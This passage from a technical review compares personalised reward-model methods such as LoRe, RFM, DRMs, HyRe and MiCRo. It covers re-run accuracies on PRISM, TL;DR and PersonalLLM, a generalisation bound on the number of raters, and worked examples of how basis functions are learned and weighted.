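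The evidence suggests that the error affects only PRISM, though this is also not fully settled. Eldagla and colleagues report that they had to extract their PRISM embeddings a second time because the error had spoiled the first set. They mention no such problem with Community Alignment, which the released code does not cover. The instructions from Bose and colleagues show that the code has a separate preparation script for each of its three datasets, so a mistake in one script need not occur in the others. The published results on TL;DR and PersonalLLM don't look like the product of such an error, because accuracies on TL;DR are modest and those on PersonalLLM vary with the diversity of the users.

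The instructions in a public copy of the code don't mention a correction, though the copy may predate the discovery of the error. Without corrected figures from the original experiments, the 71.0% on PRISM should not count as evidence for personal weights. The other published results have no known errors, but whether they are reliable depends on the re-runs.

### Re-runs on PRISM

Two groups have compared LoRe with a pooled model on the same kinds of data. Neither can have inherited the punctuation error on PRISM, because their accuracies there are far below 98%. The table shows accuracy on unseen users, first for LoRe and then for the pooled model.

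| Test | Published | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 71.0% / 61.0% | 63.1% / 64.2% | 59.7% / 60.2% |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen user | 66.2% / 60.0% | 68.6% / 67.8% | 61.0% / 59.0% |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen user | 66.7% / 64.3% | 68.8% / 68.2% | 61.0% / 60.4% |
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 93.3% / 86.4% | Not tested | 88.6% / 90.5% |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | 93.6% / 87.2% | Not tested | 88.7% / 91.0% |
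| PersonalLLM, near uniform | 96.1% / 93.1% | Not tested | 92.5% / 94.6% |

The re-run by Cai and colleagues is closer to the original design. They too used Skywork-Reward embeddings and divided a very similar set of PRISM participants into equal groups. LoRe scored 1.1 points below the pooled model on unseen users and 1.3 points below it on seen users. If the personal weights had captured stable tastes, seen users should have benefited most, since their comparisons also helped shape the basis functions.

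Lee and colleagues changed more of the design. They retrained all of their small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, instead of freezing the embeddings, together with a small network that outputs the K scores. Their PRISM users had more than nine comparisons each, over twice as many as in the original experiment. LoRe was half a point behind the pooled model on unseen users and 0.4 points ahead on seen ones. Both differences are smaller than the variation between their five runs.

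A better network might have made the difference, since results from other papers suggest that a stronger network raises the accuracy of pooled models on PRISM, up to a point. In *PEBS* (2026), a pooled model with 7 billion parameters scored 64.0% on people outside its training data, about three points more than one with 0.5 billion. Increasing the size further seems to bring little improvement. In *P-GenRM* (2026), fine-tuned reward models scored 63.3% with 8 billion parameters and 63.4% with 70 billion on a selection of PRISM's data.

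But LoRe failed to beat the pooled model on unseen users in both re-runs, so the strength of the network does not explain why personal weights gave no advantage. Bose and colleagues used a network about the same size as those that reach 63% or 64% elsewhere, so its strength does not make 71.0% look attainable with four comparisons per user either.

Absolute accuracies on PRISM need some caution, however, because the pooled model of Rezk and colleagues reached 77.9%. Comparing accuracies within one experiment is safer.

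### A small advantage on TL;DR

TL;DR is the only dataset on which LoRe beat the pooled model in both re-runs. Its advantage in the re-runs ranged from 0.6 to 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 and 6.2 points in the original paper. Cai and colleagues suggest that shared and personal structure are easier to balance in LoRe when there are few users. Each new user also supplied 50 comparisons, many more than on PRISM, which makes badly fitted weights less likely.

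Cai and colleagues found a smaller advantage for LoRe than the original paper did, mainly because their pooled model performed better. With 100 comparisons per seen user, LoRe's accuracy was 68.6%, up from 66.2% in the original paper, while the pooled model's rose from 60.0% to 67.8%, which is above LoRe's published accuracy. The published pooled model had scored below the 62.6% that Cai and colleagues measured for the unchanged base reward model. This suggests that the original pooled model was poorly fitted, perhaps because it had to learn 4,096 values from only 2,000 comparisons.

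LoRe's advantage also shrinks when the seen users contribute more data. When the number of comparisons per seen user rose from 100 to 150, the advantage fell from 6.2 to 2.4 points in the original experiment, from 0.8 to 0.6 for Cai and colleagues, and from 2.0 to 0.6 for Lee and colleagues. This suggests that LoRe partly makes up for a pooled model that has not yet learned everything the workers have in common. If the advantage came from personal tastes, more training data should have given LoRe better basis functions and a larger lead.

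This reading is tentative, because the changes are small and every experiment draws its 20 unseen users from about 40 workers. Each worker labelled thousands of pairs, so researchers could easily run a stronger test by training both models on, say, 1,000 comparisons per seen worker and checking whether any advantage remains. They could also give each new user the average weights of the seen users. If LoRe kept its advantage, that advantage would come from the shared part of the model.

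### Why LoRe fell behind on PersonalLLM

The results on PersonalLLM are harder to attribute to a lack of individual differences, because the simulated users differ by design. On unseen users in the most diverse setting, Bose and colleagues found LoRe 6.9 points ahead of the pooled model, but Lee and colleagues found it 1.9 points behind. The pooled model again scored higher than in the original paper (90.5% instead of 86.4%), but this time LoRe also scored lower (88.6% instead of 93.3%).

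A shortage of comparisons from new users can't be the main reason for LoRe's lower scores, because LoRe scored 89.4% even on seen users, who had 45 comparisons each, while PReF scored 94.4% on them with the same network and data. The problem must lie in how LoRe's basis functions were trained, and not just in how nine comparisons were turned into weights.

The basis functions may have stayed too similar to one another. During training, a comparison by user u changes each function in proportion to the user's weight on it, w_uk. If every user starts with equal weights, all K functions receive the same correction, and they can come to represent different tastes only as small random differences between them grow. PReF's SVD avoids this slow start. Similar functions would leave LoRe close to a pooled model, which is consistent with its accuracy here.

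Lee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. Their own method includes a term that keeps the basis functions apart in a shared space. Without that term, accuracy on unseen users fell from 95.1% to 91.4%, less than a percentage point above the pooled model. Still, LoRe's functions can't have been identical, because its accuracy on new users rose as those users supplied more comparisons. Measuring how strongly the K scores correlate across responses would be a direct check.

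The re-run therefore does not show that the published PersonalLLM result was wrong. Bose and colleagues trained a linear map on embeddings from a specialised reward model, and their basis functions may have separated more easily than those in the re-run, which retrained a small language model at the same time. An accuracy of 93.3% is also attainable, since Lee and colleagues' method exceeded it with the same nine comparisons per new user.

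No independent study has tested LoRe's original design on diverse simulated users. *PerSPL* (2026), a more recent comparison of personalised methods, comes close. It gives LoRe and the pooled model the same stored embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so any difference between their results can't come from the network. But its PersonalLLM users are the nearly uniform ones (α = 0.1). A pooled model already predicts 93% to 95% of these users' choices in the other experiments, so personal weights can add only a few percentage points.

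## Reward features: how the number of raters and their disagreement affect generalisation

Before training a factorised reward, a developer must decide how many people to recruit and how many comparisons to collect from each. Barreto and colleagues studied this decision with a mathematical bound and then with simulated users whose disagreement they controlled. Their reward-feature model (RFM) has essentially the same architecture as PReF and LoRe, but they call the seen users raters and the basis functions reward features. In their main simulation, RFM predicted 71% of new users' choices after ten comparisons from each, against 63% for a pooled model. With five comparisons or fewer, RFM did worse than the pooled model.

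### Two sources of error

The analysis starts from a description of how the training data arise. The developer draws a rater at random from the population that the model will serve, draws n prompts of the kind this person would ask, obtains two responses to each, and records the choices. Doing this for m raters gives nm comparisons. Take any predictor that returns a probability for a given user, prompt and pair of responses. L_train is its average loss on the training comparisons. L_true is its expected loss on a new comparison by a randomly drawn user, who need not be one of the raters. Barreto and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

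|L_true − L_train| ≤ (1/(3m)) · [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. V_within is the variance of the loss across one user's comparisons, averaged over users. V_between is the variance of users' average losses, so it is large if the predictor works much better for some users than others.

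The proof treats each rater's average loss as a single observation, because comparisons by the same person are not independent evidence about the population. This average has variance V_within/n + V_between. Asking a rater more questions shrinks only the first part. The m averages are independent of one another, so a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, Bernstein's inequality, gives the bound. When m is large, the bound is close to

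√(2g · (V_within/(nm) + V_between/m))

The first fraction depends on the total number of comparisons, regardless of who makes them, and the second depends only on the number of raters. Unlimited comparisons from 20 people would therefore still leave some error for everyone else. The bound falls to zero as the number of raters grows, even if each rater makes only one comparison.

V_between measures how much average loss varies between users, so it reflects disagreement only indirectly. Suppose half of all users want short answers, the other half want long ones, and a pooled model gives every pair even odds. Every user then has the same average loss, so V_between is zero even though the two halves disagree completely. Conversely, users with identical tastes can have different average losses if some ask about subjects where choices are harder to predict.

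### Spending a fixed labelling budget

Suppose a developer can pay for 6,000 comparisons and wants the bound to hold with 95% probability. Suppose also that V_within is 0.04 and V_between is 0.01. These variances are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Total comparisons | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 6,000 | 0.148 |
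| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 0.062 |
| 600 | 10 | 6,000 | 0.015 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 60,000 | 0.148 |

For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is always lowest when each rater makes only one, as Barreto and colleagues point out. In the last row, collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same 20 people barely lowers the bound. Among the human datasets, Reddit TL;DR is close to this extreme of few raters with many comparisons each, while PRISM is much closer to the opposite extreme.

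But with one comparison per rater, the model could not learn useful basis functions. If Maya only tells us that she prefers A to B, almost any basis function can fit her choice, with a positive weight if it scores A higher and a negative weight if it scores B higher. More generally, K unrestricted weights can fit any K choices perfectly if the score differences are linearly independent. So unless something limited how much the weights could vary between people, even a million raters with one comparison each would not help the model distinguish good basis functions from bad ones.

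Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, prove a similar result for the ideal-point model, in which all users share an unknown measure of distance between items. If each user makes no more comparisons than the embedding has dimensions, the data generally reveal nothing about the shared measure, even with infinitely many users who report exactly how strongly they prefer one item to another. But if the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways, a few comparisons per user are enough to learn the measure within each group, and the groups' results can be combined.

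With 32 basis functions, each rater should make more than 32 comparisons, so 6,000 comparisons are enough for about 180 raters at most. Once each rater has met that minimum, the bound is a good reason to recruit more raters instead of collecting more comparisons from the same ones.

The bound applies more directly to test sets, where the predictor is already fixed. If a model's accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points, its average accuracy over 20 people has a standard error of at least 1.1 points, however many pairs each person judged. This limits the precision of the TL;DR experiments, which use about 20 unseen workers.

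### What the bound leaves out

Training picks the predictor that fits the data best, so a bound for one fixed predictor isn't enough. Barreto and colleagues extend the bound to this case by replacing g with ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of predictors needed to approximate every predictor the model could learn. A personal model has a larger N than a pooled one. If all users have the same tastes, it cannot achieve a lower loss, so it may need more data to do equally well. If users disagree, it can achieve a lower loss, which may outweigh the effect of the larger N.

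However, the extended bound gives little practical assurance about new users. If every person in the population can have any weights, ln(N) grows in proportion to the population, so the bound guarantees nothing until the number of raters exceeds roughly the number of people. A further result avoids this by assuming logistic regression on a user embedding placed alongside embeddings of the prompt and responses. Taken literally, this assumption means that the model only adds a number for the user to a score that is otherwise the same for everyone. That number could shift the odds towards whichever response comes first, but the model could not represent Maya caring more than Tom about concision.

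Neither bound includes the error from estimating a new user's weights from a few comparisons. PAL's analysis does include that step, but for a model based on prototypes and ideal points.

The bound also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the eventual users, whereas developers usually recruit paid annotators from online platforms. Each rater must supply the same number of comparisons, on prompts typical of what that person would ask. The bound treats all comparisons as equally expensive, although recruiting and briefing a new rater costs more than asking an existing one another question.

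### From successor features to reward features

RFM's architecture comes from reinforcement learning. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) studies agents whose goals change while their surroundings stay the same. The reward for each step is a weighted sum, φ · w, where φ describes what happened and w gives the current goal. The total reward an agent can expect from a given way of behaving is therefore also a weighted sum, ψ · w. The successor features, ψ, are the expected sum of φ over all future steps, with later steps counting for less.

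For example, suppose an animal expects three units of water and one of food on one route, and no water and two units of food on another. When it is thirsty, with w = (1, 0), the routes are worth 3 and 0. When it is hungry, with w = (0, 1), they are worth 1 and 2. The animal can switch to the better route without exploring either again.

RFM treats each user as a new goal. It keeps the weighted sum but not the successor features, since φ scores a complete response and there are no later steps to add up. It also has to infer w from choices, because users do not report numerical rewards.

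Barreto and colleagues used Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google, as the shared network and trained it jointly with a list of weights for each rater. They used ordinary gradient descent, without the SVD initialisation used in PReF or the simplex constraint used in LoRe. For a new user, they froze the network and fitted the weights by logistic regression.

### Users with thirteen likes and dislikes

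The main experiments used prompts and pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, with new labels from simulated users. Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable properties of a response, including length, average word length, and the shares of vowels, adjectives and alliterations. Each user has a weight of +1 (like) or −1 (dislike) for each property and always picks the response with the higher weighted sum. RFM is trained only on these choices, so it has to infer the properties from them.

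The chance p that a user likes a given property controls how much users disagree. Two users have the same attitude to a property with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.50 at p = 0.5, 0.58 at p = 0.7 and 0.89 at p = 0.94. At p = 0.5, each possible user is as likely to occur as an opposite user who always makes the reverse choice, so no pooled model can do better than 50%. The standard setting was p = 0.7 with 60 raters, and each test covered 500 new users.

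When the number of raters rose from 20 to 100, RFM became more accurate on new users but less accurate on the raters themselves, because the same network had to serve more people. This fits the idea that a larger group of raters leads the network to learn basis functions that are useful for everyone. However, Barreto and colleagues lengthened training in proportion to the number of raters, so each rater supplied about the same number of labels and the total grew fivefold. The experiment therefore doesn't show how best to divide a fixed number of labels among raters. It was also far from the case where each rater supplies only one comparison, since with 60 raters the model trained on about 3,200 labels from each.

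More disagreement made the pooled model much less accurate but hardly affected RFM when it had at least 32 basis functions, so RFM's advantage grew as p approached 0.5. Opposite tastes cancel out in pooled data, but a model can still learn from them if the data identify who made each choice. If Maya always picks the longer answer and Tom always picks the shorter one, both sets of choices show that length matters.

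An earlier version of the paper isolates this effect well because it kept the new users the same and changed only the raters. Its users cared about the four qualities that GPT-4 rated in UltraFeedback. When most raters cared about just one of these qualities, adapting to each new user helped little for two of the three. Those two agreed with the majority of four typical raters on about 70% of pairs, so a pooled model could already predict their preferences reasonably well. Barreto and colleagues then replaced the raters with pairs of groups that had opposite tastes. The pooled model's accuracy fell to chance, while RFM performed about as well as before.

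They also tested raters who do not represent the eventual users, varying p for the raters while keeping it at 0.65 for new users. The mismatch hurt the pooled model much more than RFM, especially when the raters' tastes were evenly split. Pooling works only if the raters' average taste is right, while RFM mainly depends on their revealing which properties matter. But this test changed only how common each taste was. With 60 raters at p = 0.7, at least one rater is virtually certain to dislike any given property, so new users only bring new combinations of familiar tastes, as in the Attributes dataset.

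### How many comparisons a new user needs

In the standard setting, the pooled model predicted 62.6% of new users' choices. The table shows RFM's accuracy with 32 basis functions.

| Comparisons from each new user | RFM accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 70 | 78.4% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Barreto and colleagues note that RFM beats guessing even with one comparison. But it is 3.7 points behind the pooled model after five comparisons and about 8 points ahead after ten. At 30 comparisons, its 99% confidence interval is wide, from about 69% to 84%, but still lies above the pooled model's.

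Five comparisons are too few because, at p = 0.7, specifying a user's 13 likes and dislikes takes about 11.5 bits of information on average, and each choice between two responses supplies at most one bit. A system that used the pooled reward for about the first ten comparisons and then switched to personal weights would avoid most of the initial loss.

Barreto and colleagues also tested whether identifying the raters during training matters, by refitting only the last layer of the trained pooled model to each new user. With ten comparisons, this scored 62.9%, about the same as the pooled model. RFM's advantage in this simulation therefore depends on basis functions learned from labelled raters, not just on having personal parameters. More complicated networks on top of a frozen language model scored 52% to 55% with ten comparisons, and at most 57% with 100.

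### Putting the user's choices in the prompt

Barreto and colleagues tested whether Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o could infer a user's tastes from examples in the prompt, which might make personal weights unnecessary. Each model received ten of a user's earlier choices and then judged a new pair. They presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results to remove any preference for the first position. Both models scored close to 50%, against about 70% for RFM with ten comparisons.

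The researchers suggest that the models ignored the examples and relied on their own standards, which have little to do with vowels or alliteration. A further test with a simulated user who cared only about GPT-4's helpfulness scores supports this. Gemini was right 63.4% of the time without examples and 62.0% with ten, and GPT-4o was right 63.9% of the time with ten.

The wording of the prompt probably contributed to this result. It instructed the model to act as an impartial judge and be as objective as possible. It described the earlier choices as examples to help the model understand the task, without explaining that they came from one person whose next choice the model should predict. Ignoring the user's unusual tastes would have been a reasonable way to follow these instructions. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how well a language model can personalise when asked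 to.

Both models also date from 2024. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested newer models on a different task, inferring preferences that users had only hinted at in past conversations. Variants of GPT-5 answered correctly 40% to 55% of the time, so the problem persisted in the next generation. But these figures can't be compared with accuracy on pairs, and they are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. A fair comparison would give a current model the same ten choices and ask it directly to predict the user's next one.

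### Reward models in place of people

To get closer to human preferences, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as users, eight for UltraFeedback and the ten in PersonalLLM. In each round, one model was the new user and the rest were raters. RFM received 50 comparisons from the new user. It matched or clearly beat the pooled model in most cases, even though nobody had chosen the features behind the preferences.

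Reward models tend to agree, so the researchers first removed every pair on which two or fewer of them disagreed with the majority. This makes the test very hard for a pooled model. With eight reward models, only five-to-three and four-to-four splits remain. Suppose the pooled model predicts each reward model's choice from the majority view of the other seven. On a five-to-three split, it is right for the five and wrong for the three, for an accuracy of 62.5%. On a four-to-four split, it is always wrong, because removing any one model leaves three that agree with it and four that disagree. The results show that RFM can use disagreement where it exists, but not how much accuracy it would add on unfiltered data.

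### From constructed raters to people

The pooled model's 62.6% in the main simulation is close to the 64.0% that *PEBS* reports for new users in PRISM, but the remaining errors have different sources. The simulated users are perfectly consistent, so every mistake by the pooled model reflects a taste that personal weights could in principle capture. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that human preferences, by contrast, drift over time, depend on how a question is framed, and can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no weighted sum can represent.

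Inconsistency also makes each comparison less informative. If someone departs from their usual taste in 20% of choices, they will repeat 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of their choices when asked again, the same rate as people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. In this simple model, each choice provides at most 0.28 bits of information instead of one, so specifying the 13 likes and dislikes would take at least 41 comparisons, up from 12.

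Some human disagreement may reflect a lack of preference rather than differences in taste. When simulated users split evenly on a pair of responses, half of them prefer each one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that if people must choose a response and the data don't record who chose which, an even split could equally come from people with no preference. No statistical method can tell these cases apart using such data. Recording identities, as RFM requires, helps only if each person makes enough choices to reveal a stable pattern.

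Real people also share more standards than these simulated users do. Barreto and colleagues chose neutral properties, such as the share of vowels, that not everyone would be expected to like. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), where the correct answer depends on an individual's stated needs, reward models with no information about the individual still scored 70% to 75%. Many personal criteria overlap with general ones, such as clarity and constructive advice. A pooled model therefore does better with real people than with the simulated users, so personal weights can improve on it less.

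Barreto and colleagues conjecture instead that RFM's advantage would be larger with individual people than with reward models, because each reward model averages the tastes of many people. Individuals probably do differ more than averages, but their choices are often inconsistent, unlike a reward model's, so the larger differences may not be easier to predict. The closest evidence comes from other groups' tests of PReF and LoRe on human choices from PRISM, where neither method beat a pooled model on unseen users.

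## Basis functions learned without knowing who the annotators are

Most preference datasets record which response someone chose but not who chose it. PReF, LoRe and RFM can't train on such data, because they fit weights for each user in the training data. Other methods learn basis functions from anonymous comparisons and need a person's identity only when they fit weights for a new user. Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs) derive the functions from how responses vary, HyRe trains an ensemble of reward models, and MiCRo trains a mixture whose weights depend on the prompt. All three gain accuracy when the "user" is a criterion such as humour. But in a small test on simulated people, HyRe barely improved and MiCRo became less accurate. Anonymous data show differences between responses more clearly than differences between people, so the functions may miss the tastes that divide users.

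### Principal components as basis functions

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, start with embeddings e(x,y) from a pretrained network, as LoRe does. For every comparison they compute the difference between the chosen and rejected responses:

z = e(x,y⁺) − e(x,y⁻)

Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction of most remaining variation, and so on, with each direction perpendicular to all earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of Σ, the average of zzᵀ. Each direction v_k gives one basis function, φ_k(x,y) = v_k · e(x,y). PReF instead applies SVD to a table of users' choices.

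Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for length and one for how many examples a response contains. Four comparisons give the differences (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Then Σ has rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). The first component, (1, 1)/√2, has a variance of 4 and runs from short answers with few examples to long answers with many. The second, (1, −1)/√2, has a variance of 1 and separates long answers with few examples from short answers with many.

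PCA doesn't determine which end of a direction is better, so DRMs include each component and its opposite. Eldagla and colleagues point out that non-negative weights on a direction and its opposite can represent the same rewards as a single weight that can be positive or negative.

For a new user, each function's weight is proportional to exp(−loss), where the loss is the function's average Bradley–Terry loss on the user's comparisons. Suppose Maya picks a response that is two units lower in length and one unit lower in examples than the other, so the difference is (−2, −1). The weights below omit a rescaling step that Luo and colleagues apply first.

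| Basis function favours | Chosen minus rejected score | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, more examples | −2.12 | 2.23 | 0.05 |
| Shorter, fewer examples | 2.12 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Longer, fewer examples | −0.71 | 1.11 | 0.17 |
| Shorter, more examples | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Maya's combined reward falls by 0.40 for each unit of length and by 0.16 for each unit of examples. The calculation evaluates each function separately, so a single choice can't produce extreme weights as it can in PReF or LoRe, but it also doesn't find the combination that best explains her choices.

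### Accuracy on criteria instead of people

Luo and colleagues computed components from about 550,000 comparisons, some made by people and some by GPT models. They kept 50 components and added the opposite of each, giving 100 basis functions. The "users" in their tests were criteria in RPR (Reasonable Preference Reversal), such as humour and scientific rigor, and task categories in RewardBench, such as safety and reasoning. DRMs received five examples per criterion on RPR and 15 per category on RewardBench.

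| Test and embedding network | Single trained reward | Random directions, reweighted | DRMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR, 2B network | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| RPR, 8B network | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| RewardBench, 2B network | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| RewardBench, 8B network | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |

The third column gives results for the better of two ways to draw random directions. With the smaller network, random directions achieved about 70% of PCA's gain on both tests, so much of the benefit came from reweighting any varied set of functions on a few examples, which the single reward did not receive. PCA mattered more with the larger network, though its total gain on RewardBench was only 1.4 points.

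Luo and colleagues also tried an ordinary language model as the source of embeddings. On RPR, DRMs scored 79.6%, five points above the single trained reward's 74.6%. They report a 26% improvement over the single reward, but this figure matches the comparison with random directions.

### HyRe: reweighting an ensemble

DRMs take their weighting rule from HyRe (hypothesis reweighting), which Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. HyRe attaches up to 100 small reward functions to one network and trains them all on the same pooled comparisons. Each function includes a fixed random component, which helps keep the functions from becoming identical.

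To adapt to a new user, HyRe counts each function's mistakes on that user's comparisons and sets its weight in proportion to exp(−mistakes). A function with no mistakes gets 7.4 times the weight of one with two. A mislabelled comparison can add at most one mistake to a function's count, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss on it has no upper limit. On one safety dataset, ten examples raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% when HyRe counted mistakes, but only to 62.3% when it used the Bradley–Terry loss.

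Reweighting can only produce preferences that some mixture of the functions represents. Lee, Williams and colleagues tested this with separate sets of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Adapting the ensemble to harmlessness raised its accuracy on those comparisons from 50.9% to 57.7%, but a network fine-tuned on harmlessness data reached 73.3%. The functions were trained on general data and covered only part of what the new task required.

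### MiCRo: weights that depend on the prompt

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train K reward functions, called experts, together with a router. The router is a small network that reads the prompt and assigns non-negative weights w_k(x), which sum to one. Each comparison contributes the loss

−log Σ_k w_k(x) · σ(r_k(x,y⁺) − r_k(x,y⁻))

An extra term pushes the weights towards equality so that one expert doesn't get most of the weight. During adaptation, MiCRo multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−loss/τ), so a smaller τ makes the update larger. It then trains the router to reproduce the updated weights from the prompt and a description of what the user wants.

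On RPR, MiCRo scored 82.2% with 50 examples per criterion, against 65.9% for a single reward. But Shen and colleagues had built the training data by mixing comparisons made under RPR's own criteria and leaving out pairs on which all criteria agreed. When they trained on a large general-purpose dataset instead, MiCRo scored 81.1% and the single reward 80.0%, so most of the advantage disappeared once the training data no longer contained the disagreement that the test measured.

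### Sparse and diverse experts

MiCRo's experts can end up nearly interchangeable. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, found that on a dataset of Reddit answers its router gave every expert almost the same weight, and the experts' judgments had an average correlation of 0.53. They kept the architecture but replaced MiCRo's extra term with three others:

- A sparsity term penalises the entropy of the weights for each prompt, so the router concentrates on few experts at a time.
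- A balance term rewards the entropy of the weights averaged over many prompts, so every expert gets some use.
- A diversity term penalises the squared correlation between two experts' reward differences, so experts rank responses differently.

Suppose there are two experts and two prompts, one about tax and one about grief. Weights of (1, 0) for the tax prompt and (0, 1) for the grief prompt satisfy both the sparsity and balance terms. Weighting the two experts equally on both prompts would violate sparsity, and using (1, 0) for both prompts would violate balance. On the Reddit data, these terms reduced the average correlation between experts to 0.01.

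After 50 examples per criterion, the sparse mixture rose from 46.3% to 72.1% on RPR. An ordinary mixture without the extra terms rose from 43.9% to 53.5%, and HyRe from 43.5% to 49.5%. Each RPR pair comes with two criteria that reverse the preference, so a reward that ignores the criterion is right for one and wrong for the other. This helps explain the low starting points and leaves unusually large room for adaptation. The ranking also depends on the training data. When Wang and colleagues trained on votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, HyRe finished slightly ahead, at 80.0% against 79.2%.

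### A test with five simulated users

Wang and colleagues also tested adaptation to individual users on PersonalLLM, whose simulated users each combine ten reward models. They drew five users with α = 0.3, adapted each method to each user with 50 comparisons, and evaluated it on 200 more. They averaged the results over three draws of the adaptation examples.

| Method | Before adaptation | After adaptation | Change in points |
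|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture | 91.63% | 94.10% | +2.47 |
| HyRe | 93.53% | 93.70% | +0.17 |
| Ordinary mixture | 93.47% | 92.73% | −0.74 |
| MiCRo | 93.47% | 92.57% | −0.90 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the declines to entangled experts, which are hard to recombine for a new person. They suggest HyRe held up better because its simpler adaptation is more robust when data are scarce. This is plausible, since HyRe only reweights 20 fixed functions, while the mixtures retrain a whole router on 50 comparisons. But the sparse mixture improved despite retraining the same kind of router, so the experts probably matter too.

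The test is too small to settle this. A decline of 0.90 points amounts to fewer than two of each user's 200 evaluation pairs, and across five users neither mixture's decline is clearly distinguishable from chance. Part of the sparse mixture's gain also only made up for its lower starting accuracy. After adaptation, it was only 0.6 points more accurate than the ordinary mixture and HyRe were before adaptation, when they made the same predictions for everyone.

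### What varies and what divides people

The principal components of a dataset barely depend on what the annotators chose. Reversing a choice turns z into −z, which leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so the components of Σ would be the same whether annotators were unanimous, evenly split or choosing at random. The software that Luo and colleagues used first subtracts the average of z, which does depend on the choices, but this removes the average preference instead of using it.

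Luo and colleagues present an approximate argument that learning a preference direction w resembles PCA. If z averages zero and reward differences are small, they find that the best direction satisfies

Σw = (2λ/c) · w

which would make w a principal component. Here λ is a positive penalty on large weights, and c comes from approximating the logistic function. They leave its value open, but it is −¼, which makes the factor 2λ/c negative. Σ has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0. That is the right answer under their assumptions: if chosen and rejected responses are the same on average, a linear reward has nothing to learn at this level of approximation. The case for DRMs therefore rests on their test results.

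A quality can account for little of the variance between responses and still be what people disagree about. Suppose, as a constructed example, that the responses in each pair differ by 3 units in length and 1 unit in religious tone, with all combinations equally common. Maya and Tom both mildly prefer short answers (weight −0.5 on length), but Maya likes a religious tone (weight 2) and Tom dislikes it (weight −2). Each always picks the response with the higher reward. Tone decides every choice, because it changes the reward by 2 and length changes it by only 1.5. Length accounts for 90% of the variance, so it is the first component, but it predicts only half of either person's choices. The second component, tone, predicts all of them, with opposite signs for Maya and Tom. Keeping both components solves the problem here, but DRMs keep only 50 out of 2,048 or more, and a divisive quality that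 changes the embedding only slightly could be among those discarded.

Mixtures learn from choices, but they can miss the same disagreement. In Maya and Tom's pooled data, each response wins half the time. Opposite tastes like theirs look the same as indifference in anonymous data, so two opposed experts with equal weights have the same loss as one expert with a reward of zero everywhere. Shen and colleagues prove that a single reward has an unavoidable extra error when groups disagree. In this example, a mixture fitted without annotator identities has the same error. The diversity term doesn't help, because it penalizes the squared correlation between experts, and two opposite experts have a correlation of −1, which gives the largest possible penalty.

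There is little evidence on how often this happens with real annotators. The most relevant comes from *What's In My Human Feedback?* by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025). They trained a network to describe embedding differences with 32 features, without using annotators' choices or identities, and labelled the features in plain language. On Community Alignment, they then used annotators' identities to estimate how much each feature's effect varied from person to person. The effect of using paragraphs or bulleted lists varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

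So most of the ways these responses varied divided annotators much less than formatting did, even though the dataset's creators had prompted for answers with diverse values. But formatting, the most divisive feature, also had one of the largest average effects on choices and is an obvious difference between texts, so PCA might well have found it. Movva and colleagues did not compare each feature's variance with how much it divided people, which would test the objection directly. They did find that personalising the formatting feature improved AUC-ROC by at most 1.1%, with up to 16 conversations from each annotator.

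## Meta Reward Modeling and Variational Reward Factorization: methods for users with very few comparisons

When a new user has made only three or four comparisons, weights fitted to those comparisons are mostly noise. Two methods from 2026 address this by learning from earlier users how to interpret a handful of choices. Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) learns starting weights that all users share and adjusts them slightly for each person. Lee and colleagues' Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) trains a network that converts a user's comparisons into weights and estimates how uncertain those weights are. Each method beat a pooled reward model on unseen users in its developers' tests, usually by one or two percentage points on human choices. But neither group checked whether people's own weights predict their choices better than one set of weights for everybody in the same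 trained model. The gain on human choices may therefore come mainly from a better shared reward.

### Training for users with little data

An atypical choice can give a new user badly wrong weights, as Maya's example in the introduction showed. The same danger appears in real data. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal terms to five comparisons from each new user, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the shared reward.

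MRM and VRF both simulate users with few comparisons during training. They split each seen user's comparisons into two parts, infer the user's weights from the first, and update the shared parts of the model to better predict the second. LoRe and PReF instead fit each seen user's weights to all of that user's training comparisons, so their training doesn't include predicting a user's choices from very little data.

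### A shared start and one small step

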